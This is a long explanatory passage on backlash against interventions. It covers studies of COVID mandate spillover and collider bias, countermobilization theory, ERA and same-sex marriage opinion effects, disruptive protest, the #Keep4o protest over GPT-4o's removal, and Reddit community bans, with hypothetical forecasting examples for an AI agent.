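Their comparison held each state's COVID vaccination rate constant. In *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, the economist Fitzgerald (2024) reran the analysis without that control, and the result reversed. The table shows the estimated difference in uptake between mandate and ban states on the statistical model's scale. A negative number means lower uptake in mandate states.

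| Outcome | Controlling for COVID vaccination | Without that control |
|---|---|---|
| COVID boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu shots | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu shots | −0.179 | +0.079 |

Controlling for COVID vaccination may not compare states whose residents are equally willing to get vaccinated, because a mandate may itself raise COVID vaccination. Suppose that without a mandate, every state's flu-shot rate is 20 points below its COVID vaccination rate. One state bans mandates and has rates of 70% for COVID and 50% for flu. In another state, where people are more reluctant, the rates would be 60% and 40% without a mandate, but a mandate raises COVID vaccination to 70% and has no effect on flu shots.

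Both states now have a COVID vaccination rate of 70%, so the analysis treats them as comparable. The mandate state's flu vaccination rate is 10 points lower, and the analysis attributes that gap to the mandate, although the mandate had no effect on flu shots. Controlling for the COVID vaccination rate has matched a reluctant population under a mandate with a more willing population that had no mandate. Statisticians call this collider bias, which can arise when an analysis controls for something that both the policy and an unmeasured cause of the outcome affect.

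Rains and Richards had found no significant effect of mandates on COVID vaccination, and if the true effect were zero, the control would not cause this bias. But they acknowledged having too little data to detect a small effect, so their result can't rule one out. Fitzgerald also pointed to larger studies that found strong positive effects in several countries, including the United States.

Removing the control creates a different problem, because states that mandated vaccination were generally more liberal than states that banned mandates, and their residents may have been keener on vaccines anyway. In Furman University's *How effective are vaccine mandates?*, Richards acknowledged that the study had not controlled for partisanship and that other explanations were possible. Fitzgerald likewise warned that neither his estimates nor the original ones show what mandates caused.

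Rains and Richards published a reply that added measures from before the mandates, including each state's support for vaccine requirements in January 2021 and adult and child flu vaccination rates from the 2018–19 season. They kept COVID vaccination in the model, arguing that, according to reactance theory, a mandate's effect depends on how people already feel about the restricted behavior. All the new estimates were negative, and nearly all were statistically significant.

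Fitzgerald answered in October 2024 in *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"*. He agreed that the added measures could address bias from vaccine hesitancy, but argued that they could not address bias from other factors that affect both COVID and flu vaccination, such as access to health care. He also argued that since existing attitudes were now measured directly, there was no longer a good reason to control for COVID vaccination. He could not reproduce the reply's figures exactly, because its data and code were not available, but he came close. When he removed the disputed control, every estimate became positive again.

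Fitzgerald is right that the original result is too fragile to support a claim about spillover, but he has less support for attributing the reversal mainly to collider bias. The size of that bias depends on how much mandates raised vaccination across a state, and mandates for state employees may not have raised it much. Much of the reversal could come from political differences that the COVID vaccination rate had been a proxy for. The added measures of earlier attitudes barely changed most of his estimates, so they may have captured little of those differences.

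States that banned mandates are also a difficult comparison group, because the bans were themselves interventions and may have affected vaccination. Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, compared counties in states that banned proof-of-vaccination requirements with counties up to 150 miles from the state border. Where governors had imposed the bans by executive order, weekly first doses rose by an extra 38% to 44% over the next eight weeks. Neither the bans passed by legislatures nor all the bans taken together had a significant effect.

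Brosi and colleagues explain the rise as reactance in reverse, since people who had felt threatened by talk of mandates could now get vaccinated by choice. The increase was concentrated in counties with more vaccine hesitancy and more Trump voters, which fits that account. But the researchers had also proposed the opposite hypothesis, that bans would reduce vaccination by signaling that the disease was not serious, so they had an explanation for either result.

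If bans did encourage vaccination, mandate states could have lower uptake than ban states even if mandates had no effect. Measuring a mandate's effect requires comparing mandate states with similar places that had neither policy, but Rains and Richards excluded the few such states.

Brosi and colleagues cite the finding that booster uptake was lower in states with mandates, but don't mention Fitzgerald's challenge to it. An AI agent that learned about mandates from published papers could easily pick up the result without learning that it is disputed, and treat repeated citations of it as independent evidence.

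### Trust and routine vaccination since the mandates

Spillover could also take years to appear, for example if parents who resented a COVID mandate later refused routine vaccines for their children. Most studies of mandates ended too soon to detect this. *Association Between State-Issued COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Vaccine Administration Rates*, which covered 12 states and Washington, DC, followed vaccinations for only eight weeks after each announcement.

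Trust in vaccines has declined in some groups. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that Republican support for school vaccine requirements was still falling. *Who wants no kid vax law?* (2025) notes that Democrats' views had remained stable and that a sixth of Americans already opposed such requirements before COVID. In the United Kingdom, *Changing parental perceptions to childhood immunisations during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that attitudes to childhood vaccines worsened markedly between 2020 and 2022 among people who had received fewer than three COVID doses. But the fall in measles, mumps and rubella vaccination did not appear to be linked to parents' confidence in the vaccine.

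Most of the primary care physicians interviewed for *Building on Vaccine Confidence in the Aftermath of the Pandemic* thought that hesitancy about COVID vaccines had spread to other vaccines, including some childhood ones. They also blamed hostile publicity and declining trust in medical professionals. Even without a mandate, the COVID vaccine or the arguments about it can make people wary of other vaccines.

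Australia's official COVID inquiry concluded that mandates had increased vaccine hesitancy and mistrust of government. Gavi's *We can’t entirely blame COVID vaccine mandates for lower vaccination rates today*, written by a researcher who studies mandates, argues that mandates were at most one cause of the decline among many. Some people her team interviewed in Western Australia had accepted routine vaccines before the pandemic but vowed never to do so again. But vaccination has also declined in countries that largely avoided mandates. In the Netherlands, which never made COVID vaccination compulsory, routine childhood vaccination fell during the pandemic and has kept falling, according to *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on routine childhood vaccination uptake*.

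A better test would compare how routine vaccination recovered in similar countries with and without mandates. In May 2026, *More Convergence on Coercion* listed research on recovery in countries with and without childhood mandates as still to be done, so the long-run forecast of spillover remains unsettled.

The Gavi article draws on interviews with more than 130 senior people in government and policy in Australia, Europe, the United Kingdom and California. Leaders had worried that mandates would reduce trust and provoke resistance, including among people who were complying with lockdowns. The leaders went ahead because they believed mandates would save lives.

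### Making a forecast that can be checked

"Mandates will cause a backlash" is too vague to be right or wrong. Sprengholz and Albarracin could reach opposite conclusions about it because they measured different outcomes. A usable forecast has to specify the behavior, the period and the comparison group.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether to require all staff to take a course on email security. The agent predicts that staff will complete the course but resent it, and that some will stop reporting suspicious emails, which is voluntary. Completion rates can't test that prediction, because the company enforces completion. The agent should predict the number of reports and keep counting them for several months after the deadline, when people no longer have to cooperate.

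The company could introduce the course in half its offices, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. The agent might then forecast that staff in the first group will report 10% fewer suspicious test emails than the second over those six months. Comparing only offices with equal scores on a security quiz taken after the course would repeat the mistake Fitzgerald identified, because the course may have raised the scores. Using a quiz taken before the course would avoid this problem.

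The agent should also forecast the reactions of staff who opposed the course from the start separately from those of staff who welcomed it, because the two groups may react in opposite ways, as opponents and supporters did in the German experiment.

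## Countermobilization: when opponents organize

Staff who resent a compulsory security course can each stop reporting suspicious emails without discussing it. Their reaction becomes countermobilization if they organize by circulating a petition and getting their union to contest the course. An organized group can do things that the same number of annoyed individuals can't, such as hiring a lawyer or campaigning to remove an official. It also needs few members, so an agent may not detect it from an opinion survey. If 40 of a town's 10,000 residents form a campaign against a new bus route, average support for the route may not have changed.

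### What opponents need

Patashnik (2023) argues in *Countermobilization* that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. Many such grievances never lead to a campaign. SoRelle (2025) explains in a review of the book that Patashnik thinks opponents need motives, means and opportunities at the same time.

Motives depend on how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. Suppose a new parking rule costs drivers $100,000 a year. If 10,000 commuters lose $10 each, few will bother to fight it. If ten delivery firms lose $10,000 each, they all have a reason to. The firms probably also have better means, such as a trade association with a lawyer and a list of members, while the commuters would first have to find each other. Opportunities are the places where opponents can contest a decision. The United States has many,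 so a group that loses in a legislature can look for more sympathetic officials elsewhere.

Patashnik used New York Times articles to catalog backlash episodes in the US from 1960 to 2019, and found more of them since the 1970s. He also examined policies that did not provoke a backlash, including the bailout of savings and loan banks and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. An agent needs to learn from cases like these too. Policies that nobody organizes against rarely make the news, so an agent that learned only from well-known backlashes would overestimate how often policies provoke one.

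SoRelle's main concern is that Patashnik's definition of backlash may be too broad. It includes patients who organize over the cost of their health plans, which she thinks may just be ordinary politics. She suggests reserving the term for people who feel they are losing status. In North Carolina, for example, opponents of a law protecting transgender people from discrimination stood to lose no money or benefits.

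An agent has to plan for a lawsuit from a trade association whether or not scholars call it backlash. SoRelle's distinction could still help it choose a response. The city could compensate the ten delivery firms, but money would probably do little for people who feel that a law lowers their standing.

### Three routes to a campaign

An intervention can provoke organized opposition by angering people, making it easier for them to organize, or revealing something about whoever is intervening.

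Much of the recent evidence on anger concerns governments that punish climate protesters. *A fight against all odds?* (2025) found that repression affected people's intentions to protest by provoking moral outrage. In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (2026), Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues surveyed subscribers to the mailing list of Extinction Rebellion UK, a group known for blocking roads. They found that repression mostly galvanized disruptive action among committed activists. These subscribers were already involved, so the survey is evidence that anger makes existing opponents more active, but not that it recruits new ones.

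An intervention can also help opponents organize without making anyone angrier. If an agent answers forty complaints with a single email that leaves every address visible, the complainants can then contact one another. More often, the intervention gives opponents an occasion to mobilize. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes how conservative religious organizations in the US respond when a city or state considers a gay rights law. They tell supporters that their values are under immediate threat, ask them for money and urge them to contact officials. These organizations already existed, but they would have found it harder to raise the money without the proposed law.

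Finally, people learn from an intervention what the actor is willing to do, and may organize against what they expect next. The fight over the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed US constitutional guarantee of equality between men and women, was partly about what would come next. *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash* (Wheaton, 2022) recounts that Phyllis Schlafly, who led the campaign against the amendment, warned that the Supreme Court would use its wording to justify further liberal rulings. She predicted gay marriage and the drafting of women into the military. Similarly, if a moderation agent deletes a post without explanation, members who disliked the post may still join a protest, because they have learned that the agent could do the same to them.

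### Whether the public itself turns

In all three routes, people who already disagree with an intervention become more active. An intervention may also turn people who had supported its goal into opponents, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

Congress approved the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, but too few states ratified it. By the end of the 1980s, however, voters in 20 states had approved similar amendments to their state constitutions by referendum. Wheaton used these amendments to study whether a law changes the attitudes it is meant to express. His main data came from the American National Election Studies, which since 1972 had asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between full equality for women and the view that a woman's place is in the home. He counted the three points nearest equality as support for equality.

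He compared the change in support in states that adopted an amendment with the change over the same period in states that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. If support among men rose by 20 points in states without an amendment and by 5 points in states with one, the estimated effect of the amendment would be −15 points, even though support rose in both groups.

Wheaton's actual estimate for men was also a fall of about 15 points. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*, about 56% of men had supported equality before adoption. Support among men in ERA states kept growing afterward, but much more slowly than elsewhere, and Wheaton describes the amendments as setting it back by about a decade. Support among women rose slightly, but not significantly. Support among men and women together fell by 5.8 points. The Republican share of the vote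 also rose by roughly 5 to 9 points in ERA states, mostly in the elections of the 1980s.

States did not adopt amendments at random, so the states that adopted them may have differed from the others in ways that affected men's attitudes. Wheaton argues that states adopting a liberal amendment were probably becoming more liberal, which would hide a backlash rather than create the appearance of one. He found much the same result when he compared only counties on either side of a state border.

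The weakest point is the shortage of data from before adoption. Fifteen states adopted amendments between 1970 and 1976, but the survey question dates only from 1972 and the survey ran every two years. Those states have at most two or three surveys from before adoption, and sometimes none, which is little evidence that men's attitudes there had been following the same trend as elsewhere.

Wheaton explains the result with a model in which parents want their children to share their values. A new law pulls society toward the values it expresses, so parents who disagree express their own views more strongly to compensate. Parents who agree can express theirs less, because the law already promotes them. The model fits his findings that the reaction was stronger among men with school-age children, that it also appeared in sons born after the law's adoption, and that liberal and conservative men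 reacted about equally. Anger at government fits the findings less well, because trust in government did not fall significantly.

He also tested whether the campaigns had caused the change. In some states an amendment reached the ballot and failed, so people there saw a campaign but no new law. Their attitudes did not differ significantly from those in states that never held a vote. Wheaton concludes that the whole effect came from the law. But in a doctoral thesis, Esposito found that local exposure to Schlafly's campaign between 1972 and 1982 made attitudes to gender more conservative and raised the Republican vote. Her campaign lasted far longer than a single referendum, so organizers may have changed opinion in ways that Wheaton's comparison would miss.

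Wheaton reports similar reactions to many other social laws, both liberal and conservative. Looser rules on carrying guns increased support for gun control, and bans on same-sex marriage made attitudes toward gay people warmer. He found no such reaction to changes in income tax or the minimum wage, perhaps because few people base their identity on these policies.

### The case for organizers

*Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) reached a very different conclusion about gay rights. It defines backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court had legalized gay rights in Oregon, and in another, the legislature had. The third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, the control, was about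 gun control. Participants then answered questions about their feelings toward gay people and their support for same-sex marriage.

According to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, the team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013. Later that month, the Supreme Court issued two rulings in favor of same-sex couples, and within days the researchers gave the control story to a new sample. They found no backlash after the rulings or in response to any of the stories, even among groups already inclined to dislike gay people.

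If public opinion did not turn against gay rights, something else must explain the visible opposition. In their 2020 paper, Bishin and colleagues attribute it to elites (people with power or influence) who mobilize those who already agree with them. Their book *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) identifies these elites as primarily white evangelicals. To test the theory, the researchers chose an election that journalists had widely described as a backlash.

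In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned the state's ban on same-sex marriage, when only about 27% of Iowans agreed with the change. Iowans periodically vote on whether to keep each justice, and in November 2010 they removed all three who were on the ballot. No justice had lost such a vote in the 48 years since Iowa introduced these votes.

Bishin and colleagues reasoned that an angry public would have sent many small donations from within Iowa. Instead, the campaign against the three justices received six donations totaling $990,851, an average of about $165,000, and only 1% of the money came from the state. In the same election, the Republican challenger for governor received an average of $630 from 13,995 donors, and about three-quarters of his money came from Iowa.

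The votes also showed signs of targeted organizing. The question about the justices was on the back of the ballot, so the campaign told religious conservatives to turn the ballot over. About 149,000 people voted for governor but skipped the question about Justice Michael Streit in 2010, down from about 405,000 in 2002. Fewer people skipped the question in counties with large evangelical populations, a pattern absent in 2002. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose to about 36% by March 2011.

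Donation records show who paid for the campaign, but not why people voted as they did. A few rich donors could have financed a campaign that many Iowans already wanted. The county figures also can't show which individuals turned over their ballots. Still, the justices could lose without anyone changing their mind, since most Iowans already didn't support same-sex marriage. The campaign only had to get enough existing opponents to vote on a question they usually ignored.

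### What would reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Bishin and colleagues exclude opposition that elites initiate, so the Iowa campaign does not count as backlash under their definition, even though the justices lost their jobs. It does count if the test is what would have happened without the ruling, because there would hardly have been a campaign.

Another difference is that Wheaton studied people living under a new law in their own state, while the 2013 experiment tested reactions to invented news stories, two of them about a legal change in Oregon. Wheaton's results suggest that news alone may not be enough to provoke a backlash. People who lived in a state without an ERA but got their television news from a state that had one became, if anything, more favorable to equality. The Supreme Court's rulings of June 2013 were real, but they left most states'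 marriage laws unchanged, and the researchers measured the response within days.

These differences don't resolve the conflict, because Wheaton also found that attitudes toward gay people became more negative in states where same-sex marriage became legal. A study by the psychologist Eric Hehman and others may explain the conflict. According to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S*, anti-gay bias fell about twice as fast after legalization as before. But in the 15 states that had not legalized same-sex marriage themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in 2015. People may accept a change that their own state makes but react against one that outsiders impose. That can't explain the ERA results, though, because voters had approved all of those amendments in their own states.

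To settle this, researchers would need to survey the same people in many states before and after a law takes effect, and record where and when opponents campaigned. If Wheaton is right, opinion should turn against the law even where nobody organizes. If Bishin and colleagues are right, existing opponents should become more active while opinions stay about the same. Esposito's result raises the possibility that organizers first mobilize their supporters and then gradually change other people's minds. For now, an agent has better grounds to predict that a contested law will mobilize existing opponents than that it will turn supporters against it.

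### Disliking the protesters but not the cause

Research on protest also distinguishes what people think of a group from what they think of its goal. Here the protest is the intervention, and the people who may react against it are mostly bystanders.

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The movements had very different aims, including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. These effects varied little with participants' earlier politics. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified less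 with the movement. Activists face a dilemma because extreme protest can also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions.

Activists seem to misjudge this reaction. A companion paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, reports that political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought doing so would win popular support. A campaigning agent that relied on its own side's activists to predict the public's response could therefore expect a tactic to increase support when it would reduce it.

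Climate protest seems to have a different effect on support for the cause. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both studies, the extreme protest reduced support for the group responsible. In the UK study, the researchers also measured attitudes to climate change in general, and people who read about the extreme protest were more concerned about it and more willing to act. Support for the wider climate movement did not fall. It made no difference whether the protest targeted a fossil fuel company or ordinary shoppers, although the researchers had expected it to.

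Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, isolated the effect of obstruction more carefully. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters demonstrated in a park beside the ministry in the first version and blocked the street next to it in the second. In the third, they blocked the street and a driver attacked them. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with an attack. Support for their demands, feelings toward other climate activists and intentions to vote for each major party were about the same in all three groups.

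The participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them male, and were further to the left than the German public. Effects were similar in subgroups such as regular car users and voters for right-leaning parties, which makes it less likely that the unusual sample explains the result. A more serious problem is that people had already seen a lot of coverage of road blockades in Germany, and one short article may not have changed their existing views.

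These experiments compare one kind of protest with another. Like comparisons of two wordings, they can't show whether acting is better than doing nothing. University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) describes a study by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt that compared disruptive protest with no protest. Some participants read a news article about a disruptive protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in the UK, and others read nothing. Readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue. But they were slightly less supportive of the policy the activists demanded, and those who read about the blockade were more favorable to new motorways. General concern about climate change stayed the same.

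Other results are mixed. In an experiment reported in Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, 2,573 people each read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests in the UK. They were more likely than 649 people who had read none to mention the environment as an important issue. By contrast, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics reduce support for climate policies as well as for the movement.

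The disagreement is partly about what counts as the goal. After a blockade, a person can worry more about climate change and still want the government to act, yet support the motorway the protesters want to stop. The clearest finding is that disruptive protest reduces support for the protesters. Its effect on support for their cause is smaller and varies with the movement and the question researchers ask.

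### When one group affects its allies

People may also judge a group by the other groups in its movement. A radical flank is a group whose tactics, demands or beliefs are more extreme than those of its movement's moderates. It could damage the moderates by association or make them look reasonable by contrast.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *The Radical Flank* (2024). One concerned a campaign against a British university that was reducing its sustainable catering (485 participants), and the other a campaign against fracking in the United States (455 participants). Everyone read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups in the same movement. Both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or only the smaller one was violent. The researchers described the larger peaceful group in the same words whether its ally was peaceful or violent, and did the same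 for the violent group, so any difference in how people saw either group came from the contrast.

In the British experiment, moderates gained support when they appeared beside a violent group. In the American one, the moderates did not clearly gain, but the violent group lost support compared with the version in which everyone was violent. People who sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly. Both experiments measured support as intentions to join a protest or donate, which is a demanding measure. Neither found the full pattern the researchers had predicted. Joly and colleagues looked for the same kind of effect and found that a blockade did not change feelings toward Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate group.

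An agent that campaigns aggressively might therefore help more moderate groups on its own side while damaging itself, but the evidence is too inconsistent for the agent to count on this. It should forecast the spillover onto allies separately.

### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Thousands of users protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August.

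The posts expressed two main kinds of loss. About 27% described an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote that losing access to it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others wrote about grief, or addressed the model by a name they had given it.

Lai proposes that losing the choice of model turned these separate grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. To test this, Lai used lists of phrases to identify posts that mentioned a loss of choice and posts that made claims about rights, consent or having a say. Such claims appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Language about grief and betrayal did not differ significantly between the two groups, so people who mentioned lost choice were not simply more upset in every way.

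Most of the difference comes from a small number of posts. Lai graded the wording about lost choice from mild to coercive, with coercive wording including words such as "forced" or "imposed". Of the 31 posts with coercive wording, 16 (51.6%) made claims about rights. Of the 41 posts that said plainly that a choice was gone but didn't use coercive wording, 14.6% made such claims, no higher than the share among posts that barely mentioned choice. Lai treats the jump as suggestive rather than definitive.

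The study shows how protesters described their grievance, but it can't show that removing the choice made them protest. The direction of cause is uncertain, because someone who already sees the change as a violation of users' rights will naturally write that OpenAI forced it on them. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have a large influence on the percentages. And because every post in the sample carried the protest's hashtag, researchers would also need to examine users who were unhappy with the change but never joined in to find out what turns a complaint into a protest.

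Lai's explanation is still plausible because it fits what researchers know about how such protests start. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving an organization) and voice (staying and trying to change it). Many #Keep4o users felt that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so switching to a competitor would not bring it back. Relatively few wrote about switching, which left voice as the remaining option. They also had what Patashnik's theory requires: a loss that mattered to them, a hashtag that made it easy for strangers to find each other, and a company that could easily reverse its decision.

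An agent planning the same change could have predicted that some users would object to losing GPT-4o and recommended keeping it as an option from the start. Users who disliked GPT-5 would still have complained, but they would have had less reason to campaign. Users may also have learned from OpenAI's quick reversal that protest works, which could encourage some to stage outrage as a threat in future.

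### Three outcomes to forecast separately

A reaction model should forecast support for the actor, support for the goal and organized opposition separately, because combining them into a single score for public opinion would hide the differences that matter most to a decision.

Suppose an agent runs a campaign for a cycle lane and is considering a public message that criticizes local shopkeepers by name. It might predict that the share of residents who trust the campaign will fall from 50% to 40%, that support for the lane will stay at 55%, and that the chance of the shopkeepers' association suing will rise from 5% to 30%. The message would seem harmless if the agent tracked only support for the lane. Tracking only trust would lead it to expect damage but miss the risk of a lawsuit, which could stop the lane altogether.

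Each forecast needs different information. To predict support for the actor and the goal, the agent can use surveys with separate questions about each. Questions about the goal should also separate the specific demand from the broader cause, since residents may want safer cycling but oppose this bike lane. To predict organized opposition, the agent needs to know who would lose most, whether they already have an organization and money, and where they could next contest the decision. Predictions of organized opposition are also easier to check, because lawsuits, petitions and donations usually leave public records.

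The length of the forecast period also matters. In Iowa, opponents did not publicly launch their campaign against the justices until August 2010, 16 months after the ruling, when an election gave them an opportunity. An agent that stopped watching after a year would have missed the campaign. For the cycle lane, the agent should find out when the next council election or court deadline falls and extend its forecast at least to that date.

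## Polarization and displacement: evidence from online platforms

A campaign for a cycle lane can leave average support at 55% while supporters grow keener and opponents more hostile. An agent that tracked only the average would miss this polarization. Some of the best evidence on such changes comes from online platforms, where researchers can follow the same accounts before and after an intervention, and sometimes follow users who leave for another site.

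### Two kinds of polarization

Opinion polarization is the distance between groups' positions on an issue. Researchers can measure it as the gap between the groups' average positions or as the standard deviation of everyone's positions.

Suppose residents' views of a cycle lane run from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favor), with half the town at −0.2 and the other half at +0.2. A campaign then pushes the two halves to −0.5 and +0.5. The mean stays at 0, but the gap between the halves grows from 0.4 to 1.0. The standard deviation, which here equals each resident's distance from the mean, rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

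In real towns people also disagree within each half, so the standard deviation can change without a change in the gap between the two groups' averages. For two groups of equal size, the variance of the whole population (the standard deviation squared) equals the average variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap. More disagreement among the lane's supporters would therefore raise the standard deviation even if the gap stayed the same. An agent should also record each group's average, because it can't tell from either measure whether one group moved or both did.

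Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own group and how warmly they feel toward the opposing one. If Democrats and Republicans on average rate their own party at 75 out of 100 and the other party at 25, affective polarization is 50. It falls to 45 whether they warm to the other party by five points or cool toward their own by five. It can change while everyone's opinions on policy stay the same.

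### Showing people the other side

A common proposal for reducing polarization is to show people more of what their opponents think. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Twitter. In October 2017 the researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow a bot for a month. Each day the bot retweeted 24 messages from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side, which the researchers did not disclose in advance. Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

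Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. Republicans therefore showed backlash, with no benefit to offset it, since neither party moved toward the other. Pooling the parties would have hidden most of this, because the average participant moved only about 0.04 points while the gap between the parties widened by about 0.14.

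Bail and colleagues also report a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the bot's tweets. This estimate is calculated as if the offer changed only their views. Other Republicans also followed the bot and probably read some of its tweets, so 0.60 is likely too high.

The result may not apply to milder kinds of exposure. The bots shared messages from prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and the researchers paid people to read messages they might otherwise have scrolled past. The researchers also could not rule out that Republicans reacted to seeing more politics of any kind.

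Changing what a platform shows by default seems to have had less effect. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) describes an experiment by Guess and others on the algorithms that select posts on Facebook and Instagram, conducted over three months around the 2020 US election. Changing the algorithms had little or no effect on polarization. Other academics doubted that the result would generalize, because Meta, which owns both platforms, was taking emergency measures at the time.

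### Correcting people in public

Corrections rarely strengthen people's false beliefs (the "backfire effect"), but people may still behave worse after a public correction. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* describes a field experiment by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. Bots that looked like real people replied politely that the story might not be true and linked to a fact-check.

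Over the next 24 hours, the accuracy of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in them about 3% more toxic. Their original tweets did not get worse. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to social concerns such as embarrassment. People put little thought into retweets, so a distraction would affect those most. The effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to share the user's politics, which is evidence against partisan anger as the cause.

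This is a very small backlash. Whether it outweighs the benefit depends on outcomes these figures don't measure, such as how many onlookers read the correction and stopped believing the story. A moderation agent could avoid the problem by sending the correction privately, but then onlookers would not see it. Rand suggests reminding users that accuracy matters, without singling anyone out. In earlier work, he and others found that such reminders improved the quality of the news people shared.

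### Banned communities and where they went

Displacement happens when an intervention moves unwanted behavior somewhere else. Suppose a forum closes a section where members write 1,000 abusive posts a week, and those members then write 200 a week in its other sections. The forum records a drop of 800. If they also write 500 a week on a new site, the real drop is 300. If they write 900 there, the closure has increased abuse by 100 posts a week, though the forum still records a drop of 800.

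In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned several communities for harassment. One, r/fatpeoplehate, had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule overweight people. Another was devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, compared about 25,000 people who had posted in these two communities with similar Reddit users who had not. They listed hateful words typical of each community and counted how often both groups used them elsewhere on the site.

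About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of the comparison group. Relative to that group, those who stayed used 91% fewer of the listed words, and users of the racist subreddit who stayed used 81% fewer. With a longer list that included less clearly hateful words, the drops were 82% and 59%. The word lists came from the banned communities themselves, so the counts would not include the same contempt expressed in new terms.

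Many users moved to other parts of Reddit, but hate speech there did not increase significantly among either the newcomers or existing members. Some tried to start again in subreddits with names like r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit banned these too or they died out within weeks. The ban worked on Reddit itself, with little sign of backlash there.

Other users regrouped on Voat, a rival site, where Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames that exactly matched those of r/fatpeoplehate users. They concluded that the ban "likely did not make the internet safer or less hateful", but this was a judgment, because they had no comparable measurements from Voat.

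In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) measured what happened on the websites that two Reddit communities moved to. The communities were r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move, and used unchanged usernames to identify some of the people who had moved.

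The table shows the measured changes. Software rated how likely each post was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

| Outcome | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts in the whole community | −55% | −73% |
| Daily posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Posts by a typical user who moved | −43% | −31% |
| Share of such a user's posts that were toxic | +32% | +10% (not significant) |

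Posts per user rose because the people who followed their community to a new site had been its most active members, while occasional users dropped out. The typical person who moved posted less than before. An agent that judged the reaction from activity per user would wrongly conclude that the ban had provoked a backlash among those who moved.

The rise in toxicity among r/The_Donald's users is harder to dismiss because it was measured in the same people before and after the move. But it did not cancel out the fall in activity. By these figures, a user who had written 100 posts on Reddit, 5 of them toxic, would write about 57 on the new site, roughly 4 of them toxic. This estimate is rough because the toxicity figure covers only people who wrote at least one toxic post in each period. Since many users did not move, the total number of toxic posts across the two sites probably fell.

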